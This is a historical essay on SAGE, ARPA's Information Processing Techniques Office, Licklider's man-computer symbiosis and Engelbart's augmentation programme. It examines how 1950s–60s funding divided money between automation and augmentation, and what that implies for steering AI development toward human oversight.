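# Cold War funding of human augmentation and its lessons for steering AI development

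## Automation and augmentation in military computing, 1951 to 1961

In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research arm of the United States Department of Defense, began funding both artificial intelligence, the attempt to build machines that think by themselves, and research on computers that would help people think. Both had roots in the military systems of the 1950s, above all in SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence network in which very large computers and rooms full of Air Force personnel shared the work.

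Automation means building a machine that does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means building one that makes a person better at a task they still direct. For example, engineers could automate the task of deciding whether an aircraft on a radar screen is friendly by programming a computer to compare its path with the flight plans on file and label it without anyone checking. They could instead augment an officer's judgment by having the computer show him the path and the likeliest flight plan together, and let him decide. Oversight is a separate concept, which in the present debate about AI means people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. In the radar example, an officer has oversight if he can find out why the computer labelled the aircraft hostile, look at the radar returns himself, change the label and call back the fighters.

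Advocates of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, now ask governments and philanthropies to favour tools that help people oversee AI over AI systems that act alone. ARPA's record is evidence on whether funding can steer technology this way, because the agency funded both augmentation and automation from one budget and each contributed to the other.

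### Air defence by hand

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, and it had aircraft that could carry such bombs over the Arctic to the United States. American air defence then depended on human operators for detection, evaluation and interception, according to IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959), the manual for the SAGE computers that replaced the manual system. *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public lecture by two SAGE veterans and a historian, describes the Ground Observer Corps, which at its peak had 305,000 volunteers watching the sky with binoculars from 8,000 posts. The volunteers mistook birds and civilian aeroplanes for Soviet bombers. Commanders ignored their reports because bombers would have arrived before an air base could check a real sighting.

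George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the committee that the Air Force set up to find something better. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, its members worked out that a bomber could fly high for most of its journey and cover roughly the last tenth beneath the radar beams. The only remedy they saw was to place many radars close together on the ground. The committee wanted a computer to combine the radars' signals, which had to happen while the aircraft were still in flight. Valley telephoned several computer manufacturers, but they thought he was a crackpot.

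The computer Valley needed, Whirlwind, was already on his own campus at MIT. It had begun as a controller for a Navy flight simulator, and the Navy was planning to cut its yearly budget from $1.15 million to $250,000, according to the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999). In September 1950 Valley's group flew an aircraft past a radar at Hanscom Field in Massachusetts, sent the radar signal to Whirlwind over a telephone line, and watched the result appear on the computer's monitor. In 1951 a study by 28 scientists endorsed the plan, and MIT started the laboratory that would carry it out, soon named Lincoln Laboratory.

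### Inside a direction centre

SAGE was a system for command and control, the military term for how commanders gather information and issue orders to direct their forces. Planners divided the country into sectors, each with a direction centre in a four-storey concrete blockhouse. The Boston sector's centre was responsible for the coast from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles of ocean. Each centre had two identical computers, one in use and one in reserve, and more than a hundred officers and airmen.

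Radar reports came in first, as digital code sent over voice telephone lines. *Sage*, by the system's designers Everett, Zraket and Bennington, gives the rate as 1,300 pulses a second. Flight plans came by teletype. Voice reports were entered into the computer by hand, on punched cards or through a keyboard.

The computer then built the composite picture. Each radar measured positions relative to its own location, so the program first converted every report to a common frame of reference. It calculated each aircraft's position and velocity, which together made a track, and updated the track as new reports arrived. It also continuously compared tracks with flight plans, counted how often an aircraft strayed from its course, and alerted the operators each time.

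Operators saw the picture on 19-inch screens. The computer generated about two hundred different displays every two and a half seconds. Each operator received only those his job required, though he could call up others, and the program could force an urgent one onto his screen. He responded with buttons or a light gun. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes the gun being used to assign an identification number to an aircraft on the screen. Some consoles had a second, smaller screen for text, which could show an operator, among other things, why the computer had rejected what he had just tried to do.

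Decisions went up and down a chain of people. An Air Force film, whose narration Earnest and colleagues reproduce, follows one interception. Tracking operators notice a track that matches nothing they know and pass it to the identification section, where other operators judge it hostile. An alarm sounds in the weapons section. The senior director and the senior weapons director assess the threat, and the track goes to a weapons director, who decides to send fighters. An intercept director takes charge of the fighters and watches them on his own screen while the computer works out their headings and transmits them. The computer then guides the pilots home. The film is publicity and shows everything going right, but it does show that the designers meant people to declare aircraft hostile and commit weapons, using a picture drawn by the computer.

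### Why it was only semi-automatic

Everett and colleagues list the tasks they thought people did better than the computer. Operators could relay the computer's results by telephone or radio to neighbouring installations and to weapons. They could also recognise certain patterns faster than any computer of the day, and make more sense of them. The designers considered the most important task to be making tactical judgements, such as identifying an aircraft or choosing which weapons to commit.

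Some of these reasons for relying on people were likely to last longer than others. People were needed to relay messages only until equipment could do it, and in SAGE that equipment soon arrived. Intercept directors at first radioed pilots a heading, speed and altitude, but a digital link later sent the computer's instructions to a small display in the cockpit. Computers might also take over pattern recognition as they improved. The decision to send armed fighters against an aircraft is harder to hand over, because a commander has to answer for it however fast the computer is. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who advised Lincoln Laboratory in the early 1950s, complained in 1958 that many of SAGE's operators were there mainly to do what had proved impracticable for the machine.

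SAGE therefore combined automation and augmentation. It automated the work of the clerks who had plotted aircraft by hand, and it augmented the directors, who still gave the orders but saw far more than their predecessors had. The same tracking program and screens did both, so the Air Force could not have bought either without paying for most of the other.

A seat at a console also did not guarantee oversight of the whole system. In the 1998 lecture, Les Earnest, who worked on weapons at Lincoln Laboratory, describes his group's review of Bomarc, a missile that SAGE was to control. Bomarc had a test mode in which crews sent mock firing commands to missiles on the ground. An engineer noticed that if someone sent those commands and then turned the switch from "test" to "operate" without resetting each missile, every missile would rise and fire. Boeing, which built Bomarc, quickly produced a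 fix. Finding the fault took an engineer with time to study the design, which an operator in the middle of an air battle did not have. When Earnest later led the team that certified Bomarc for nuclear warheads, the standard covered people as well as circuits, requiring that no one person acting alone be able to launch.

The first direction centre went into operation on 1 July 1958 at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey. The National Research Council estimated that the finished system cost between $8 billion and $12 billion. It was remarkably dependable. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory figures, both computers in a centre were out of action at the same time for less than four hours in an average year, when other computers were down for weeks. The historian Paul Edwards, in the same lecture as Earnest, thinks SAGE probably would not have stopped a raid, because an enemy could easily have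 jammed the radars, and he says that many of the tests were fudged. Long-range missiles had also replaced the bomber as the main threat before the network was complete. SAGE is good evidence of how able engineers with almost unlimited money divided a job between people and computers, though no war tested whether they had divided it well.

### Batch and interactive computing

SAGE's operators also used a computer differently from nearly everyone else. In batch computing, a person prepared a whole job in advance, usually on punched cards, and handed it over to a machine that worked through one job after another. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes users coming back later that day, or days later, to collect a printout. In interactive computing, the person sits at the machine, gives an instruction, sees the result and gives the next one. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the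 Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) counts SAGE as a break with the batch-processing "number-crunchers" of its day because people worked with it on a problem as the problem unfolded. Requests for information at a SAGE console took seconds.

SAGE's programmers had no such luxury. James Wong, one of them, remembers decks with a single instruction on each card. He could leave a deck for the staff to run during the day, but if he wanted to be in the room when his program ran, he had to come between midnight and dawn.

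The difference matters for augmentation because batch computing suits only problems that a person can state completely beforehand. Somebody who is still working out the question needs to try something, look at the result and try again, which is impractical with a day's delay between tries. The obstacle to working this way was cost, because a large computer sits idle most of the time if it has to wait for one person to think. Few uses other than air defence could bear that expense.

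### ARPA and the study of November 1961

ARPA had no part in SAGE and began with no interest in computing. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, Van Atta judges the satellite a modest technical achievement with a massive psychological and political effect. On 7 February 1958 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, signed the directive creating ARPA. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* lists the agency's first concerns as space technology, defence against ballistic missiles, and solid propellants. Russell argues that President Eisenhower wanted it outside the Army, Navy and Air Force so that he could balance their rival claims to space and missile work. Within about two years most of the space projects had gone to the new civilian agency NASA and to the armed services. ARPA's budget fell from $500 million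 in fiscal 1959 to just over $200 million in fiscal 1961, and people in Washington were asking what the agency was for.

By the time the first SAGE centres opened, the armed forces had started some 25 other computerised command-and-control systems. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for money to improve command and control, which he wanted to be more flexible, more selective and "under ultimate civilian authority at all times". He was demanding oversight of generals and weapons more than of computers, and he left open how much of the work computers should do. In June the Pentagon's research directorate gave the problem to ARPA. According to the National Research Council's account, it suited the agency well because no service yet regarded computing for command as its own territory.

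ARPA asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, to set criteria for using computers effectively in command and control, to set goals for the growth of automated capability, and to list problems that needed faster research. The institute's study group delivered its report, *Computers in Command and Control*, in November 1961.

The group took an automated command-and-control system to be the Defense Department's ultimate goal. The words "automated" and "automation" appear throughout its report, and the group looked into artificial intelligence as a means of automating problem solving and decision making. It also concluded that people commonly overrated what computers could do at the time, and that a command's personnel must "still" be its "dominant information processing elements". The founding document of ARPA's computing programme thus made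 automation the long-term goal but required people to remain dominant in the meantime. The group based that requirement on the state of the technology, and such an argument for keeping people in charge weakens as machines improve, as the argument for SAGE's radio relays had.

The report recommended research in four areas:

- better techniques for formulating problems, analysing them and writing programs
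- better procedures and languages for communication between machines and their users
- basic research on pattern perception, concept formation, problem solving, learning and decision making
- more dependable computers and related hardware

Only the second area is plainly augmentation. The first and fourth would help anyone who used a computer, for any purpose. The third is hard to classify because an engineer might use a theory of how people recognise patterns and solve problems to decide what to put on a commander's screen, while the same theory, written as a program, might do part of the commander's job. A funder who wanted to support only augmentation in 1961 would have had trouble deciding whether to fund it.

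The list did not constrain ARPA much either. It omits time-sharing, a technique that lets many people use one computer interactively at once, which the agency soon backed heavily. Jack Ruina, who had become ARPA's director in 1961, cared more about scientific quality than immediate military use. When he established the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) in 1962, he meant it for fundamental computing research that would eventually contribute to command and control. Missile defence took up most of his time. He hired Licklider that October to run the office and largely left him to decide how much to spend on each of the study group's two aims.

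## The case for augmenting people, 1957 to 1962

When Licklider arrived at ARPA in October 1962, he had already spent five years arguing that computers should help people think. He was a psychologist who studied hearing, and in 1957 he had left MIT for Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He made his case most fully in an eight-page paper, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). The month he joined ARPA, Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, finished a much longer report with a similar aim. The Air Force, which had paid for SAGE, supported both men through its Office of Scientific Research. Licklider credits the office in a footnote with most of the funding for the work behind his paper, and Engelbart wrote his report under contract to it.

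Both men expected that the right computer would let people solve problems they could not solve without it. Neither based his case on the danger of machines acting alone, which is the main reason people now give for favouring augmentation in AI.

### A SAGE for scientists

In August 1957 Licklider wrote a manuscript titled "The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking". He wanted to give scientists and engineers something like what SAGE gave air-defence commanders. He proposed a set of centres, each with a large computer and a very big memory, and telecommunication lines joining the centres for related fields. People would speak to the computer through a microphone, write with a stylus on a surface that doubled as a screen, enter curves and graphs, or type. SAGE's consoles already offered something similar to each of these except speech, which was well beyond the technology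 of the day. The centres would rely on time-sharing, in which several people use one computer at once, and the manuscript is one of the earliest documents to use the term in this sense.

Licklider expected the centres to need programmers, maintenance staff and "impedance matchers", who would help the users operate the equipment. Research on how people work with machines had mostly concerned staff like these. He was more interested in the users, whom he called thinkers.

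IBM and American Airlines took a different idea from SAGE than Licklider did. Their reservation network, Sabre, also connected many people to a central computer, but every user followed the same fixed procedure. Scientists at Licklider's centres would instead use the computer for purposes its programmers had not foreseen.

In November 1958 he presented the idea to the Air Force on behalf of a committee studying what people would do in its future systems. By then he was calling it man-computer symbiosis, meaning a close partnership in which a person and a computer solve problems together in real time. He told the Air Force that SAGE was a poor preview of this because it was too much "a matter of men aiding the machine". In 1960 he described systems like SAGE as ones that had "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal".

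Licklider's complaint fairly describes the work of the operators who relayed messages and keyed in reports, but it fits the directors less well, because SAGE's designers had built the displays to support their judgement. He was right, though, that a designer who automates everything possible and leaves people the rest has not asked what those people do well.

### Licklider's study of his own time

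Licklider could find no study that timed the mental work of scientists or engineers the way factory engineers timed manual work, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He soon found that the main thing he did was keep records, and he recorded less detail than he had planned.

J. C. R. Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent more time finding information than digesting it, and hours plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. At one point he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understood speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the results comparable. He then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

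If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, Licklider could have spent his whole day thinking instead of 15 per cent of it, which is almost seven times as much (1/0.15). If it had only halved the preparation time, each piece of work would have taken 57.5 per cent as long, and he would have finished about 1.7 times as many. These estimates leave out any gain from choosing better problems, which may have been larger. Licklider admitted that he often chose what to work on by its "clerical feasibility, not intellectual capability", so faster clerical work might also have led him to better problems.

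The study is weak evidence. Licklider was both its only subject and its observer, and he already believed the conclusion. He said himself that the sample was inadequate and that he hoped he was not typical. Thinking is also hard to separate from preparation, because people sometimes notice things in data while they plot it. But the example of the six experiments does not depend on the exact percentage, and researchers of the time would have recognised it.

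A machine that plotted graphs would have augmented Licklider and automated his assistant's job, much as SAGE did for its directors and plotting clerks.

### Who would do what

Licklider thought people and computers had complementary strengths, and he divided the work between them accordingly. People can change their plans when they learn something new, but they are slow and make mistakes. The computers of 1960 were fast and accurate, but they did only one or a few simple operations at a time and followed a program written beforehand.

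| Part of the work | The person | The computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | Sets them, "at least in the early years" | None |
| Hypotheses | Thinks of them and asks the questions | Turns them into models and tests the models against data |
| Data | Indicates roughly which data matter | Finds, converts and plots the data |
| Evaluation | Defines the criteria and judges the results | Makes elementary evaluations where formal statistics apply |
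| Recognising patterns and relevance | Leads | Helps as far as it profitably can |
| Unlikely events | Handles them and fills gaps in the program | Carries out the routine work between decisions |

He did not expect the division to stay neat. If a person and a computer both found precedents for a decision, and the computer then suggested the action the person already favoured, nobody could easily say whose contribution had settled the matter. He pointed out that SAGE already suggested courses of action.

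The partnership aimed to bring computers into the work while a person is still trying to state the problem, and to make them useful when time is short. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow, and gets the results next week, long after the battle has ended. The results are twenty feet of paper covered with numbers, from which he learns only that he should run a simulation.

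### What had to come first

None of the equipment for this existed, and Licklider set out five obstacles.

Licklider wanted to spread the cost of a large computer over many users by time-sharing. He predicted that within ten or fifteen years "thinking centers" would combine such computers with the functions of a library, and that a network would connect the centers to one another and to their users.

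The second was the size of computer memories. Storing much of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, cost billions of dollars. Licklider proposed storing mainly figures and references and leaving the rest in books, which he admired as pieces of engineering.

The third obstacle was finding things in a large memory. Licklider was impressed by his BBN colleague Edward Fredkin's idea of the trie, in which a computer stores a name one character at a time and each character leads to the place where it can look up the next. "Egan, J. P." and "Egan, James" share a path until the letters differ. The computer can therefore find a name by following its spelling, without searching the whole file, and a user who gets the initials wrong has to go back only a step or two.

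The fourth obstacle, language, was possibly the most serious. People give one another goals, but they had to give computers every step in order. Licklider remarked that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route. He saw two ways to let people give computers goals. Researchers could write programs that worked out how to reach a stated goal, or small routines that a person could call by name and string together like words in a sentence. He thought the routines would be simpler and ready sooner, but that researchers had neglected them.

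Licklider turned last to displays and controls. Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter. He wanted a desk surface that a person and a computer could both draw on, and a wall display for teams. He also wanted speech recognition, because a general could not be expected to learn to type. He thought a company president could usually wait for a briefing, but a commander might have ten minutes to make a critical decision. Real partnership would need a recogniser with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, and he reported that several organisations would gladly undertake to build one in five years.

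A funder who accepted this list would have had to pay for artificial intelligence as well. AI researchers were chiefly interested in programs that find their own way to a goal, and they were also interested in pattern recognition, which includes speech recognition. Licklider's 1957 manuscript had already listed artificial intelligence among the steps towards building the system. He wrote that a machine made partly in man's image would be much easier to couple to a man.

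### An interim of perhaps fifteen years

In his 1958 talk, Licklider made fun of the idea that computers would soon run everything. He described a president pressing a golden button, lights flashing, and the computer announcing, "I am glad that you asked me that question." Licklider thought it would take ten to twenty years before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. By 1960 he was citing an Air Force study group that had put the date at 1980.

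Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then believed only humans could do. He noted that a program by Herbert Gelernter at IBM already proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students, and made similar mistakes. He preferred to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" by conceding their point about the distant future, and the word "other" shows that he counted himself among them.

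His case for symbiosis therefore rested on the period when people could use it before machines overtook it. If it took five years to build and machines overtook it in 1980, that period would last fifteen years. "The 15 may be 10 or 500", he added, but he expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

This argument does not depend on an accurate forecast, but the interim must last much longer than the five years needed to build symbiosis. The shortest estimate in his 1958 talk was ten years, which would have left people only five years to use it. If capable machines had been five years away, the argument would have given no reason to build symbiosis. Like the 1961 study group's case for keeping people dominant, the argument weakens as AI gets closer, which is when people who favour augmentation for the sake of oversight most want it.

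### Engelbart's person, tools and training

Engelbart started from the world's problems. *A Lifetime Pursuit*, a biography by his daughter Christina Engelbart, dates his idea to 1951, when he got engaged and began to ask what an engineer could usefully do with a career. He had been a radar technician in the Navy and knew that a machine could put information on a screen, so he pictured people sitting at screens, moving through information and working on it together. A colleague at the University of California, Berkeley, warned him that he would never be promoted if he kept talking about it, and in 1957 he moved to the Stanford Research Institute.

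Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defines his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as he needs to, and find solutions. He thought that few people were working at the limit of their intelligence. A person who has grown up without cars or telephones may have excellent faculties and still be unable to drive through traffic or make a call. What such a person lacks is what a culture has built up to extend those faculties, and Engelbart sorted it into four kinds:

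- artefacts, the physical objects people use, from pencils to computers
- language, which includes the concepts a person thinks with as well as the symbols for them
- methodology, the procedures and strategies by which a person organises work
- training, the practice that makes someone good at using the other three

He argued that engineers should treat the trained person and these means as one system, because a change in one part allows changes elsewhere. A machine that let a writer copy and rearrange passages quickly would save typing, and it would also let the writer put down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards. The writer might then take on more complicated arguments.

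In the only experiment in his report, Engelbart made a writing tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick. He wrote a passage with it more slowly and less precisely, and when he hurried he had to write larger. He suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records and perhaps developed different ideas. The experiment shows that a bad tool hinders writing, but it cannot show how much a better one would improve thought.

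Engelbart illustrated the improved system with an architect designing a house-sized building on a steep hillside. The architect sits at a screen three feet on a side, with a small keyboard and a pointer, and works with a computer that Engelbart calls the architect's "clerk". He asks for a perspective view of the site, then points to two spots, and the computer gives the distance and height difference between them. He specifies an excavation, a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch concrete walls, and the building takes shape on the screen. He looks at it, moves the whole structure about five feet and looks again. Then he checks whether sunlight reflected off the windows could blind drivers on the road above, and the computer works out that one window will throw a strong reflection between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He also enters the daily movements of the people who will use the building,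 and the computer shows where they will get in one another's way.

The architect makes every design decision, and the computer shows him the consequences of each while he can still change it. He also keeps lists of his specifications and considerations, which grow into a linked record of the thinking behind the design. Another architect, the builder or the client can load that record into a computer, follow the reasoning and add notes. Such a record would be useful for oversight, because people who did not make a decision could examine the reasons for it. Engelbart valued the record as a way for people to build on one another's work.

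### Bootstrapping

Engelbart planned to begin with the people who would build the tools. He recommended giving four to six researchers a computer with a display and telling them to make themselves better at their own work, which was largely programming. They would use each thing they made to make the next, an approach he later called bootstrapping.

Engelbart chose programmers partly for practical reasons: they already worked with computers, their problems did not require much reference material, and success was easy to test by checking whether a program ran. His strategic reason was that gains in toolmaking could compound. If each round of tools made the group 10 per cent better at building tools, ten rounds would make it about 2.6 times as good (1.1¹⁰). This assumes that every round helps with toolmaking in particular and that improvements do not become harder to find. Engelbart had no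 data on either point.

He also wanted little formal measurement at first. He thought any progress would be obvious, and if nobody could see a gain after a year or so, it would be time for more scientific methods. This suited quick experiments, but it left the inventors to judge their own inventions. The report's most impressive figures come from a passage of fiction rather than from results. In it, a character named Joe, who demonstrates the system, says that three people using it together are perhaps ten times as effective as three without it. Engelbart presented the whole programme as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

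Licklider put time-sharing first among his prerequisites, but Engelbart did not want his laboratory to spend time on it yet. He proposed that the computer respond immediately to the researcher at the screen and do other people's work only when that researcher left it idle.

### What the AI researchers wanted

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in their proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

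In his 1958 paper "Programs with Common Sense", McCarthy wrote that his ultimate objective was to make programs that "learn from their experience as effectively as humans do". He proposed a program that would reason from plain statements of fact. For example, if a user told it that he was at his desk, that his car was at home and that he wanted to get to the airport, it would deduce that he should walk to the car and drive. In a 1961 survey, Minsky divided the field into problems of search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction.

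Allen Newell and Herbert Simon also wanted to explain human thought. They and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compared its present situation with its goal, chose an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeated the process. They compared its steps with those of students who talked aloud while solving the same problems. In 1958 Newell and Simon announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem.

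The two camps differed mainly in what they counted as success. If a person had to step in and help Newell and Simon's program, the program had failed at that point. Licklider would have judged the same episode by whether the person and the computer together reached the answer, and Engelbart by whether the person had become more capable. Researchers could pursue these goals with many of the same programs. Licklider cited Newell, Simon and Shaw's work as progress towards his own aims. Engelbart listed artificial intelligence among the fields his group should borrow from, adding only that nobody needed to wait for more intelligent computers before starting.

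The people in AI and augmentation overlapped too. Minsky had been a student in Licklider's seminar at Harvard in the late 1940s and later named him as a mentor. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, worked with Licklider and Fredkin at BBN on a time-sharing system for a small computer, the PDP-1. The system served two users at first and later five, and Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990), a tribute to Licklider, describes it as one of the earliest of its kind. Time-sharing was the first item on Licklider's list of things that augmentation needed.

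### Did either man argue from danger?

Advocates of augmentation could have cited the danger of autonomous machines. In May 1960, two months after Licklider's paper appeared, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might give a fast machine a purpose they did not really want and be unable to intervene before it had acted. Licklider knew Wiener's work and paraphrased him in his remark about travellers to Los Angeles.

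Licklider comes closest to such an argument when he gives people the job of handling unlikely events. He says that each event may be improbable but that their combined probability is often too large to neglect. A modern advocate of oversight could use this as a reason to keep a person in the system, but Licklider's worry is that the machine will have no routine for what has happened and will stop being useful. In discussing military command, he calls it dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision, and his remedy is to connect the commander more closely to the computer. His remark that people will set the goals "at least in the early years" is strong evidence that he was not worried about machines with goals of their own. Anyone with that worry would have stopped to discuss the later years, but he goes straight on to hypotheses.

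Engelbart wanted to augment people because their problems were growing more complex and urgent faster than their ability to deal with them. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a shorter version of the report, gives the same reason. In one of Joe's demonstrations, the computer takes what Joe calls the executive seat, choosing the questions while he answers, and he describes this as a convenience. The best evidence that Engelbart also worried about the technology itself comes from a biography that his daughter Christina first wrote in 1986, well after the report. She writes that he foresaw digital technology outrunning people's habits and skills, and leading to a trend of automating their activities when it could have augmented them. Even there, the concern is that organisations will waste what people could do, and she does not suggest that machines will escape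 control.

Their arguments gave funders good reasons to support augmentation but no reason to hold back automation. In 1961, Licklider drafted a report for an Air Force Scientific Advisory Board committee that was considering artificial intelligence and man-computer symbiosis together. He presented symbiosis as the more practical of the two but recommended that the Air Force fund both.

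## How ARPA divided its computing money, 1962 to 1969

In April 1961, Licklider advised the Air Force to fund AI as well as symbiosis. He would soon face the same choice with his own budget. His draft report, "The Cerebral Frontier", also covered bionics, which borrows ideas for machines from living things, and researchers in all three fields wanted Air Force money. He included AI because "intelligent and dedicated young research workers" were "eager to explore" it, by which he almost certainly meant Minsky, McCarthy and others who had helped him at BBN.

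Licklider followed his own advice at ARPA by funding both AI and interactive computing. IPTO funded both throughout the 1960s, under three directors with different ideas of where computers were heading.

### A computer the Air Force did not need

ARPA's first computing contract began with a surplus computer. In 1961 the Air Force no longer needed the Q-32, a very large computer it had ordered as a back-up for SAGE. The System Development Corporation (SDC) in Santa Monica, California, which had written much of SAGE's software, was running short of Air Force work. The Pentagon's research directorate assigned both problems to ARPA, which shipped the computer to SDC and budgeted $5.8 million for the company to run war games and study command and control.

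Ruina, the agency's director, said in an interview quoted by Telepolis that the idea of working with computers came from his staff. He agreed because hardware was becoming very powerful and people seemed to have few uses for it beyond numerical calculation.

In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), Licklider described how he got the job. He went to see Ruina with Fred Frick, a psychologist at Lincoln Laboratory, and argued that the problems of command and control were really problems of how people and computers interact. Ruina and Eugene Fubini, a senior Pentagon research official, agreed, and Fubini convinced the two psychologists that one of them had to take the post. Neither wanted to leave his research, so they decided by tossing a coin.

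Licklider disliked much of what he found at SDC. The company was using the Q-32 for batch processing, and its researchers were improving existing methods instead of developing the new ones he wanted. He did admire a translucent desk on which a person could write proofreader's marks and watch the computer make the corrections. He had SDC convert the Q-32 to time-sharing and gradually reduced its contract to about a third of the original sum by 1964. Meanwhile, the office's total budget rose from $9 million in fiscal 1963 to $13 million in fiscal 1964, and most of the increase went to universities.

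### The first nine organisations

Licklider planned the rest on the back of an envelope. He thought a laboratory needed at least $300,000 to be useful, because it had to have a computer and people to run it. He wanted one laboratory to have well over a million. He thought he could afford about ten, and he wanted them in clusters, because when only one group worked on a problem, nobody knew whether to believe its results. In Cambridge, groups at MIT, Harvard, Lincoln Laboratory and BBN reinforced one another, and he hoped to create something similar in California.

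He also wanted to promise each laboratory three years of funding, because he did not expect to stay long and wanted to "get things committed so it can't go away". But a budget committed three years ahead could fund only a third as many projects.

By the spring of 1963 he was funding nine organisations:

- MIT
- the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh
- Stanford University
- the Stanford Research Institute, where Engelbart worked
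- the University of California, Berkeley
- the University of California, Los Angeles
- SDC
- Information International, a computing company
- Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge, an aerospace company

Eight of the nine did work related to time-sharing, and four of those eight also received money for AI. The AI money went to Newell's group at Carnegie, McCarthy's at Stanford, Minsky's at MIT, and a group at SDC that worked on heuristic programming, which means writing programs that solve problems by rules of thumb.

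Time-sharing was an odd priority for an office that was supposed to improve command and control. The 1961 study that led to IPTO did not mention it, and the early systems were too weak to run the graphical displays a commander would need. Wesley Clark, who designed computers at Lincoln Laboratory, had opposed time-sharing at MIT in 1960 for this reason. His TX-2 gave one person at a time the whole machine and a good screen. Licklider knew these machines well because Clark had introduced him to them.

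Cost savings alone do not explain why Licklider put time-sharing first, though they were his public argument for it. He and Clark had written in 1962 that cost mattered less in critical military systems such as SAGE, and that it was "no longer wholly uneconomic" for one person to think with a medium-sized computer.

Licklider's plan for a network of "thinking centers" explains it better, because people who share a computer can also share the programs and information stored in it. In 1963 he sent the groups he funded an eight-page memorandum addressed to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network". He spent three pages imagining a psychologist at a console using such a network for research. He gave no direct military reason for building one, saying only that the armed forces needed solutions to many of the problems that researchers would meet in trying to use it.

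Licklider could fund AI at ARPA without changing his mind about symbiosis, because AI researchers were working on some of the obstacles to it that he had listed in 1960. When he led BBN's research on the library of the future, he listed AI among its five subjects, along with information retrieval, the organisation of memory, language processing and communication between people and machines.

Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that Minsky and McCarthy, whose work he funded, cared mainly about AI and regarded interactive computing as a convenient way to write AI programs. Licklider funded AI because it would help people use computers. The same grant could serve both purposes without anyone having to decide which took priority.

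He was careful about what he promised the military. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) says he considered AI central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command and control. In his 1964 paper on the subject, he made the more modest claim that AI researchers were working on problems that "happen to be relevant and basic" to the military's needs, and he did not promise an automated command system.

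### What this meant for Engelbart

Engelbart had the clearest plan for augmentation of anyone IPTO funded, but IPTO's preference for time-sharing slowed his work. He had asked for his own computer and an interactive workstation. Licklider funded him quickly, in early 1963, but told him to connect a display to the Q-32, which was several hundred miles away at SDC and did not yet have a working time-sharing system. Engelbart later called that first year "very unproductive".

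ARPA was never Engelbart's only sponsor. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for his 1962 report, and as his group grew into the Augmentation Research Center (ARC), NASA and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center also contributed. Having several sponsors gave him some protection when one wanted something else, but his laboratory also depended on officials in several agencies continuing to believe in an unusual project.

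### Project MAC

By 1964 MIT had overtaken SDC, receiving about $3 million a year for Project MAC, which began in 1963. MAC stood for both "Machine-Aided Cognition" and "Multi-Access Computer", and people also read it as "Man and Computer". DARPA's *Project MAC* calls the project the world's first large-scale experiment in personal computing.

MIT called Project MAC a project and not a laboratory because it would draw on existing groups, including Minsky's in AI, Douglas Ross's in computer-aided design and Martin Greenberger's in human-machine systems. Licklider let MIT choose many of the individual projects, but he told Robert Fano, who wrote the proposal, that it had to include time-sharing, graphics and artificial intelligence. He also insisted on a program that displayed models of protein molecules, because he needed dramatic examples of what an interactive computer could do.

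Project MAC received $25 million between 1963 and 1970, according to the National Research Council. The council gives two figures for the part that went to AI. In its chapter on AI, it says the project spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, or about $770,000 a year. In its account of Project MAC, it says MIT's AI laboratory received $1 million through the project, but it doesn't give the period.

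The two figures agree if the $1 million was also an annual sum, from a year when the project was larger. Project MAC's $25 million, spread over seven or eight years, averages $3.1 million to $3.6 million a year, and a third of that is $1 million to $1.2 million. The $1 million is unlikely to be the total for the whole period, because that would be only 4 per cent of the project's money. If AI's share stayed at about a third throughout, Minsky's side of the project received roughly $8 million.

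Not all of the other two-thirds went to augmentation, since much of it paid for the time-sharing system, which everyone on the project used, including the AI researchers. A programmer who could test an idea and see the result at once could work faster, whether he was writing a design tool for engineers or a program meant to reason by itself.

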